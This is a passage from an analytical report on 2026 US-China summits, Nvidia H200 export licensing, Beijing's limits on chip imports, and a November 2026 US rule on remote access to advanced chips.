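The other points covered the general relationship, the coming summits, the wartime alliance and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The Chinese list does not include chips. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), a Reuters report on both governments' statements (its headline figure is in Singapore dollars), includes no chip measure either.

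The White House announced only a "consensus on recommendations" for lower tariffs on non-sensitive goods. American exporters of farm products, wood and cosmetics would benefit, as would Chinese makers of toys and small appliances. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. and China to Cut Tariffs on $60 Billion of Goods*, reported that experts did not consider this a major breakthrough.

The new AI dialogue went further than the one discussed in May because both governments announced it and set a month for the next exchange. They still had not agreed on any limits for AI systems.

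By September, China had met its soybean target but was behind on the $17 billion of other farm goods it had promised to buy, according to Bessent. US officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths, which the White House had presented as a gain in May.

Before the summit, AsiaOne reported that people familiar with the plans expected Trump to maintain firm export controls despite Xi's objections.

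### How analysts judged the summits

Most analysts thought the two meetings had steadied the relationship but settled little. CSIS found that the May summit produced little movement on chip controls, despite Huang's presence and the issue's importance to the administration. It concluded that meetings between leaders, which favour symbolism over detail, are poorly suited to resolving technology disputes.

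In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert views, University of Memphis sociologist Junmin Wang called the Beijing summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. But Wang also saw gradual progress in a six-month mutual easing of tensions, including the American decision to allow H200 sales and China's pause in mineral controls.

The September summit got a similar reception. AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) called it "heavy on pomp but light on substance" and described its biggest policy announcement, the truce extension, as modest. Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) reported that major differences over trade and AI remained. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions still open.

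Edgard Kagan, a former White House official now at CSIS, thought the results were thin because Trump believed the United States would grow stronger over time, while Xi believed it was in steep decline. If both leaders expect to be in a better position later, they have little reason to make large concessions now, and a two-month extension suits them both.

### Was there an unstated bargain?

A secret understanding would not appear in a fact sheet, so its absence from the official texts does not rule it out. There are several reasons to suspect one. In May, the White House listed large Chinese purchases but almost no American concessions. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Trump then hinted that "something could happen", and by August the first sizeable deliveries had arrived.

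| 2026 | Licences and shipments | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Nvidia disclosed its first H200 licence | Kessler's bureau gave Congress details of the licence |
| March and April | Chinese companies placed orders, then told Nvidia they could not complete them | Lutnick: Beijing had not let its companies buy |
| Mid-May, Beijing summit | About ten Chinese companies cleared; no deliveries | Greer: chip controls not discussed; Trump: the H200 "did come up" |
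| July | A small number shipped | Kessler: "minimal exports" so far |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent had received chips | No official linked the deliveries to a Chinese concession |
| Late September, Washington summit | Licences still in force | No chip deal announced |

The July and August entries come from AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) and Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

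Washington made its main concession well before China promised the Boeing order, which does not fit a simple exchange of chips for purchases. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, and by March Huang was saying that Nvidia had permission to supply "many customers" in China. American officials could have used the licences to improve relations before the summit, but that would make them a goodwill gesture unless China had promised something beforehand.

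The main change after the May summit was that China began to let in chips it had been keeping out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the August deliveries came under case-by-case import licences. If the presidents did reach an understanding about the H200 in Beijing, Xi most likely agreed to admit some of the chips as a favour to Trump, who wanted Nvidia's sales and the US government's 25% share. Nvidia's access to China would then have been Beijing's concession.

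A simpler explanation, though, is that Beijing had reason to allow some imports regardless of what Trump asked for. Chinese AI companies were so short of computing power that spring that many had to ration their users' access, the Taipei Times reported.

Washington may have become more generous after May, as the reported limit for each buyer rose from 75,000 chips that month to 100,000 in August, but these figures were unofficial and came from different outlets. Under the May limit, ten companies would already have been entitled to up to 750,000 chips in total, more than the nearly 580,000 that BIS had approved by November 2026. The totals do not indicate that the May summit led to a large increase in licences.

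Wang's idea of a gradual mutual easing is more plausible than a secret contract. Each government may have avoided provoking the other and responded to restraint in kind, without trading specific steps. The H200 decision could fit that pattern, but it is hard to describe as a concession made in return for the mineral pause, because that pause had begun a month earlier, paired with the American pause on the subsidiaries rule.

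The one-sided list from May has other possible explanations. The truce was very valuable to China because it kept American tariffs down. AP reports that Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan after the Beijing summit, and Beijing would probably value that pause more than H200s it was reluctant to buy. In December 2025 the administration had also shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. CSIS reports that officials had worried the sanctions would damage the trade deal.

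The evidence is strongest for the Salt Typhoon decision because it includes a reported motive. The evidence for the arms sale is mainly its timing, which is no stronger than the timing of the chip deliveries. But both cases show that Washington had things besides chips to offer Beijing, so an unexplained Chinese purchase is not evidence of a purchase made in exchange for chips.

### What the timing can show

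Dates can rule out some explanations. A licence that BIS issued in February cannot have been a response to a promise China first made in May. They can also show which government acted after a meeting, and in the summer of 2026 it was mostly China.

They are much weaker evidence of a bargain. The presidents met so often that almost any decision fell near a summit. Every day between the May and September meetings was within ten weeks of one of them. Officials also tend to save announcements for summits, including announcements of deals that companies had been working on for months. A Boeing order and a chip licence can therefore appear in the same week without either depending on the other.

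Washington's reaction when China fell behind on its farm purchases is a better test of whether the H200 licences were granted in exchange for them. If they were, American officials would probably have threatened the licences once the purchases lagged. Bessent complained about the purchases, but no official is known to have threatened the licences, and the chip deliveries began while China was behind. This is evidence against a strict exchange, but not against a loose understanding that neither side would have enforced so closely.

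On the public evidence, the two governments traded tariff restraint for purchases and promises on minerals at the summits. Nobody in either government has said on the record that Nvidia chips were part of the deal.

### How either side could back out

China's farm pledge lasts until the end of 2028, while the American side of the truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless Washington renews it. The shorter term lets the United States review China's conduct every few months. It also gives Chinese buyers a reason to spread out their purchases, since they would lose their leverage if they bought everything early and Washington then let the truce lapse.

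China can fall behind on its purchases without formally breaking the deal, because airlines can postpone orders and importers can blame prices. On rare earths, the White House accepted an even looser promise to "address" its concerns, which Beijing can claim to be doing while shortages continue.

The published terms of the two summits did not cover the H200 licences. BIS could refuse new ones without breaking those terms, and Beijing could stop the chips at the border by withholding its own import licences.

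## Why few licensed chips reached China

Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington approved for China. By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had received about 20,000, although BIS had licensed nearly 580,000. American conditions delayed and limited the first sales, but from the spring Chinese restrictions did more to keep the chips out.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential BIS licensing files. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter of them, between December 2025 and May 2026. The buyers' names and numbers below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000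 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Other buyers | about 308,000 | None listed |
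| Total | nearly 580,000 | 300,000 |

In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* named the retailer JD.com as another approved customer, and Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. They may account for much of the remaining 308,000.

None of the named companies had permission to buy more than 75,000 chips from one supplier. The Financial Times put the limit at 100,000 in August, but The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* found no record of a change.

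The committee also said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. Mast wants tighter export controls, and the committee's wording leaves open whether any of those firms smuggled chips.

### What Nvidia delivered

Nvidia planned to send China 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any to China, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. BIS tables dated 11 May 2026 marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped".

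On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments" of "H200s and equivalents" had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that he called the quantity "trivial". Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS was by then licensing a wider group of buyers.

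Within weeks, ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each. Together, these made up 3.4% of the H200s that BIS had approved by May and 13% of what the two companies could buy from Nvidia.

In the latest count, from 6 November, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips, enough for six to eight companies to get 10,000 each. On those assumptions, Nvidia had delivered 10–14% of the approved H200s. The true share would be lower if BIS approved many more chips after May.

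Nvidia did not explain its November halt to shipments or say whether it would be permanent, Reuters reported. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms about "national security dynamics" changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales at the time. The decision could have come from the US government, the Chinese government or Nvidia itself.

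*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. That doesn't show that the sales are over for good. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also left them out of its August forecast, in the same quarter that it made $2.4 billion in such sales.

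### The Hong Kong condition

Reports from August and September appear to conflict over whether H200s were entering mainland China. On 19 August, Reuters cited a Financial Times report that China had let in small batches. In September, BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported that the chips could go no further than Hong Kong and could be used only there.

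Both accounts can be largely right. Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, and it required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, according to James. A small batch could therefore cross the border while customs stopped the rest. AsiaOne's November report supports this explanation. Three people told Reuters that China had admitted some H200s in recent months but had not approved large-volume imports. BGR was probably wrong only in treating the general rule as having no exceptions.

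Hong Kong is part of China but lies outside the mainland's customs border. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the processors to Hong Kong and use them there, according to The Standard. Engineers on the mainland can still access the chips over a network. Hong Kong already handled more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May, The Next Web reported.

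Using the chips in Hong Kong may also have helped companies satisfy both governments. According to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, the American licences required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Chinese regulators told companies to use them only abroad. Blockport is a weak source, but the January rule supports its account of the American condition, because BIS presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants H200s for a site outside China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a company using the chips there could comply with both conditions.

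Electricity is a serious obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot power most of the chips that have to stay there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

Roughly 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. That number is hard to reconcile with other figures. It is higher than the total BIS had approved by May. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in the quarter that ended in October, its $2.4 billion would work out at $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price. BIS may have granted more licences after May, and Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips. The two people may also have overestimated the number. Even half as many would be several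 times what Chinese companies appear to have received.

### Which limits were American and which were Chinese

| Limit | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review by several US departments | United States | Delayed the first licence until late February |
| Ceiling in each licence | United States | No more than 75,000 chips from one supplier for each of the named buyers |
| Testing in an American laboratory | United States | Nvidia had to route chips from Taiwan through the United States |
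| Pause on orders | China | Companies held back purchases in the spring |
| Import approval | China | Only small batches entered the mainland |
| Hong Kong condition | China | Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland |
| November halt | Unexplained | Nvidia stopped shipping |

For a few weeks, Washington was slower than Beijing to clear sales. Beijing blocked the H200 at customs in January, then two weeks later conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips in total, according to The Next Web. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis by early February. But the State Department wanted tougher terms to stop China from using the chips in ways that would harm US security, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*.

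By spring Washington had issued licences, but Beijing was holding up the sales. Chinese officials told technology companies to pause their H200 orders. The State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a supply-chain security review to reduce dependence on American chips, The Next Web reported. In May Nvidia was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*.

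American conditions still caused some difficulty. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* described the route through the United States as one of the terms Beijing would have to accept before deliveries could start. On 31 May the Commerce Department clarified that companies headquartered in China or Macau needed licences wherever they operated. In July Nvidia removed more than half its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers. The clarification and the removals mainly closed indirect routes and should not have stopped a licensed sale to Tencent.

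The stockpile in Hong Kong is good evidence that by the autumn the Chinese limits mattered more than the American ones. If Nvidia sent those chips under licence, they had already passed the American checks and needed only Beijing's approval.

### Why Beijing restrained its own buyers

Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they got, and had reportedly ordered about two million by January. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In a notice that month, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each. The notice did not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

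ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits, according to AsiaOne. The order, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, shows that the companies were still interested in Nvidia.

Beijing's main public explanation is self-reliance. In January, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths", RTÉ reported. Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was trying to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the missing sales, but the self-reliance explanation fits with the $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres that China drafted in June.

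China has security and commercial reasons to rely on its own chips. A data centre that runs on Chinese chips is less exposed to another sudden US ban like the one on the H20, and Chinese chipmakers need large customers while their products are still catching up.

In July Beijing loosened its restrictions slightly, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could receive permission to buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 for all companies combined. Buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). They could use the H200s to train models, but officials wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models for users).

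Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the change would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the shortage soon. Splitting training from inference let Beijing ease that shortage without giving Nvidia the whole market.

### What Nvidia promised Beijing in 2020

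In 2020 Beijing had been trying to secure Nvidia's chips. Nvidia needed approval from China's competition regulator to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment for linking computers in data centres. In its review, the regulator set the supply conditions that Chinese officials later accused Nvidia of breaking.

On 7 December 2026 CBS News reported that Nvidia had made a "secret agreement" with the Chinese government that year. Citing Chinese corporate and government filings, it reported that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get round US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia chips. Nvidia did not tell investors about the agreement for more than three years, and CBS News said it was hidden from the United States until the week before the report.

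Beijing obtained the undertakings from Nvidia by using its power over a merger. It did not have to offer Washington anything, so they are not an example of Washington trading chip access for a Chinese concession. Nvidia had committed to supplying Chinese customers while its own government was restricting what it could sell them.

In 2020 Beijing wanted a dependable foreign supplier. By 2026, after four years of American controls on advanced AI chips, it was limiting purchases from the same supplier even when Washington allowed them.

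### Was Beijing holding out for better chips?

McGuire interpreted China's refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic, and Beijing may have tried it again with the H200. The first refusal would have looked successful, because four months after Chinese authorities discouraged H20 purchases in August 2025, Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power. If Beijing turned down the H200 too, it might hope to be offered a version of Blackwell.

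This would explain why China accepted a shortage that was hurting its own companies so much. It would also explain why Beijing kept allowing some imports, since a complete ban could have persuaded Washington that China no longer wanted American chips.

But the details of the restrictions fit the protection of Chinese chipmakers better. Beijing let companies train on H200s but reserved inference for domestic processors, which it had no need to do if it was waiting for Blackwell. It drew that line where its own industry most needed help. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 while letting in some H200s, apparently for the same reason. Huawei could rival the H20 by early 2026 but lagged far behind the H200, according to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis.

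The easing in July is consistent with either explanation. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had dismissed the idea of selling cutting-edge technology to China, so Beijing may have concluded that it would not get Blackwell chips and settled for H200s. The shortage of computing power was also reason enough to let in a few chips.

Beijing didn't have to choose between these aims, because refusing H200s helped Huawei whether or not Washington improved its offer. Still, industrial policy accounts for more of what Beijing did. If Washington licensed the B30A, the weaker Blackwell chip, Beijing's response would be a good test. Admitting the chip freely would make it much more likely that refusing H200s was a negotiating tactic. A similar quota and another instruction to keep the chips in Hong Kong would point to protection of domestic chipmakers.

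### What an unused licence is worth

Washington gains little bargaining power by approving chips that Beijing will not let in. If China meant to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, raising the limit for each buyer from 75,000 to 100,000 would have mattered little to Chinese officials, because BIS had already approved nearly three times that total by May.

ByteDance and Tencent valued the licences more than the Chinese government did, but they could not approve rare earth exports or lower China's tariffs. To trade the licences for those concessions, the United States would have had to bargain with the officials who were telling the companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips.

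Threatening to cancel the licences would have put little pressure on Beijing. Cancellation would have hurt Chinese companies that needed H200s for training, but it would also have sent more business to Huawei, as Beijing was already trying to do. The threat would be stronger if China's shortage of training chips got worse.

AsiaOne describes the H200 arrangement as "a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but in his testimony to Congress, Jensen Huang described negotiations only between himself and Trump. If Beijing did take part, it probably conceded little for the chips, since it later blocked most of them.

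The licences were still useful to Beijing because it could admit more chips whenever China's own industry fell short. The stock in Hong Kong made that option more secure, although Nvidia could still send the chips it owns elsewhere. Chips that Chinese companies already own give Beijing a reserve against the next American ban, and Beijing is not known to have promised anything in return.

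## The November 2026 chip curbs and China's response

On 16 November 2026, with the trade truce still in force, the United States tightened China's access to Nvidia chips through a new BIS rule. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. President Trump left for Asia the same day and was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week. China accused Washington of departing from an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But eight days after the rule appeared, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

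### Renting what China could not buy

A company that rents computing power never takes possession of a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) had confirmed in May that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that owned them.

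Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, is not on the Entity List, although Washington added Inspur to it in 2023. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that traced the shipments. The servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, whose engineers could use them remotely without the chips entering China.

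Those computers alone were worth more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, although Aivres shipped the computers over almost two years. Their chips were also better than any the US government would license for China.

The Institute for Progress forecasts that at the end of 2027, rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7%. If the rule ended all these rentals, China would have to expand its other sources by almost half to reach the same total. The real effect will be smaller, because the rule has several exceptions and BIS can license some rentals.

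### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It covers data centres outside the United States that serve companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

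The rule applies only to a "significant" volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,840, so 758 of them would exceed the threshold, as would slightly more than 200 of the top Blackwell chips. BIS had licensed several Chinese companies to buy 75,000 H200s each, about a hundred times the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that share their workloads over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites.

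If Aivres wanted to send more Blackwell servers to a data centre in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, the rule would apply at several points:

1. Aivres would need a licence for the destination alone. BIS now requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.
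2. It would also need a licence because of the customer if it knew that the data centre would provide ByteDance with computing power above the threshold. This second requirement would apply in any country outside the United States.
3. If the data centre took on ByteDance only after the servers had arrived, its operator would need the licence.
4. If the data centre was already serving ByteDance before 19 November, the operator would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

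BIS reviews applications under the new data-centre control case by case, so it has not banned the rentals outright. It has also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large ones. BIS reasons that recommending videos does not threaten national security in the way that training an advanced model can. But the same chips can do both, and American officials will find it hard to tell from outside what a data centre in Malaysia is using them for.

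Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). The rule is meant to keep computing power from China, but it regulates exports, and chips in American data centres have not been exported. American authorities can also inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

The rule also makes it harder for companies from China and other restricted countries to have AI chips they design made abroad. Factories that make advanced processors have to presume that a customer's design is a restricted AI chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designs from these companies.

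The effect of the curbs depends largely on enforcement. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, but it relies on data-centre operators to find out who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", and suggests that the industry consider submitting public comments on the threshold.

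### The dispute inside the administration

The week before the rule appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all favoured restricting Megaspeed, but only the Commerce Department could do it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) had already reported that he confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in person.

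Bessent seems to have won the argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit others for their own regulations, and Lutnick's department may have chosen the wording to distance itself from the rule.

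On 16 November, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed acting on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump said relations with China were very good at the time and that he could see both sides of the argument.

Trump was only guessing at Lutnick's motive, but if he was right, the truce had restrained American enforcement, a concession to China that was not in the published terms and that neither government ever announced. That evening the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement. They said that the Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and that the Justice Department had later taken the lead in a criminal inquiry. An active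 criminal case can be a reason to delay other measures, but the statement does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the blacklist.

Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive also affected the politics of the rule. He stepped down the week before it appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the affair and the Republicans' midterm defeat had strengthened the case of those in Washington who wanted tougher measures against China. For about two weeks, they did not have to contend with Huang as Nvidia's chief.

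The campaign to restrict rentals began before the scandal. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House had passed it. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing a loophole that Beijing had been "exploiting for years". The rule remained in place after Huang's return. On 5 December the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed it on its home page, with a set of answers for companies that had to comply.

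### Beijing's accusation

China responded on 17 November, before the presidents met. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against "common understandings" between the two sides. He also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning Washington's use of US law to control what companies do in other countries. China had attempted something similar in October 2025 with its rules on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths.

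China's commerce ministry said that the American measures "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said that China would take countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", but it named no measure and set no deadline, which left Beijing free not to act. In the full Chinese statement, in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), the ministry calls on Washington to return to settling differences through consultation.

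Neither ministry cited a promise that Washington had broken, and the published terms of the truce contain no promise about rented computing power. The consensus the ministries had in mind was probably what Stan calls an "unwritten bargain", in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Their view has some support, because the one technology control in the written truce, the subsidiaries rule, was a new American restriction that Washington agreed to suspend. Beijing could reasonably have expected Washington not to replace it with another.

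The United States can answer that it never agreed to freeze its chip controls. Jamieson Greer had said the two sides did not discuss the controls at the May summit. If so, the presidents could hardly have reached a consensus on them there. US officials also thought Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. An unwritten bargain is hard to enforce because each government can decide what the bargain covers and whether the other has kept it.

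Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response before Trump travelled. They therefore knew that the rule might damage relations with China, and issued it anyway, days before the presidents met. The Shenzhen meeting gave Xi a chance to demand its withdrawal in person. Whatever he said, Washington kept the rule, and China did not announce any retaliation in the following days.

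### The minerals extension and the Boeing order

China's pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse, but the commerce ministry extended it on 24 November. Bloomberg said the extension aligned the pause with the rest of the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, but China's state news agency gave the new end date as 27 January.

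Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing 737-8 jets, a quarter of the 200 aircraft the White House had listed in May. Both announcements followed Trump's effort to persuade Nvidia to take Huang back. Bloomberg wrote that there was "no evidence the moves were connected", and the people it interviewed disagreed about how much Huang had to do with them.

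Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it several days early to send Trump a message. He said "the Jensen Huang thing is a huge victory" for China, because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology to the country whatever his officials wanted.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai rejected the idea of a reward for Huang. He thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, and that this did not mean it had accepted the new rule. "Beijing retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further," he said.

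Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was holding back to give the United States time to decide what it wanted, because it recognised that different American agencies had "different practices". He said China had "many options" and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies.

Zhao's and Zhou's explanations fit the dates better than the idea of a reward. The extension continued what China had already been doing for a year, and the deadline three days away is enough to explain its timing. The Boeing order helped to meet a pledge from May, and an order for 50 aircraft usually takes more than a few days to negotiate. Wilder's suggestion about the early announcement is plausible, but it concerns only the choice of day. However, Zhou works for the ministry that issued the threat and has an interest in presenting inaction as a choice.

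China also had reasons to avoid a fight with Washington that had little to do with chips. Xi faced a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and was in the middle of a purge of senior officials. He was also due to see Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where he could raise the rule directly.

### Can Washington tighten controls after a bargain?

A comparison with the autumn of 2025 suggests that it had become easier for Washington to tighten export controls without Chinese retaliation. In 2025, China announced its broad controls on rare earths ten days after the United States issued the subsidiaries rule. In November 2026, Washington issued a rule that threatened nearly a third of China's expected computing power, and eight days later China extended a concession.

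It is too early to tell whether Beijing has accepted the new rule. The most disruptive requirement, for data centres that already serve Chinese companies, does not take full effect until February, and China will have its next opportunities to reconsider before then.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce expires, and so does the American suspension of the subsidiaries rule |
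| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the new rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | China's pause on the minerals ban ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served Chinese companies must have a licence |

China extended the pause by two months before any operator had reached the deadline for getting a licence or cutting off an existing Chinese customer. By late January Beijing will know more about how strictly BIS intends to apply the rule, and it can then let the pause expire if the prospects look bad. That is consistent with Zhou's statement that the response depends on the damage.

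Washington also chose a measure that the truce did not explicitly forbid. Restricting rentals broke, at most, an unwritten commitment, whereas bringing back the subsidiaries rule would have reversed a written one. The exceptions for recommendation systems and American data centres may have limited the harm to Chinese companies enough to make a strong response unattractive. A bargain on one control therefore does not stop a government from tightening another, but the other side can still treat the new control as a breach and retaliate at a time of its choosing.

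No American official has linked the rule on the record to a Chinese concession. BIS justified it entirely on security grounds, arguing that rented chips could be used to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The explicit links came from Beijing, which said the rule broke an understanding, and from Trump, who thought concern for relations with China might have delayed action on Megaspeed. Because the rule was a restriction, China gave nothing in return for it, but continued to carry out promises it had made earlier.

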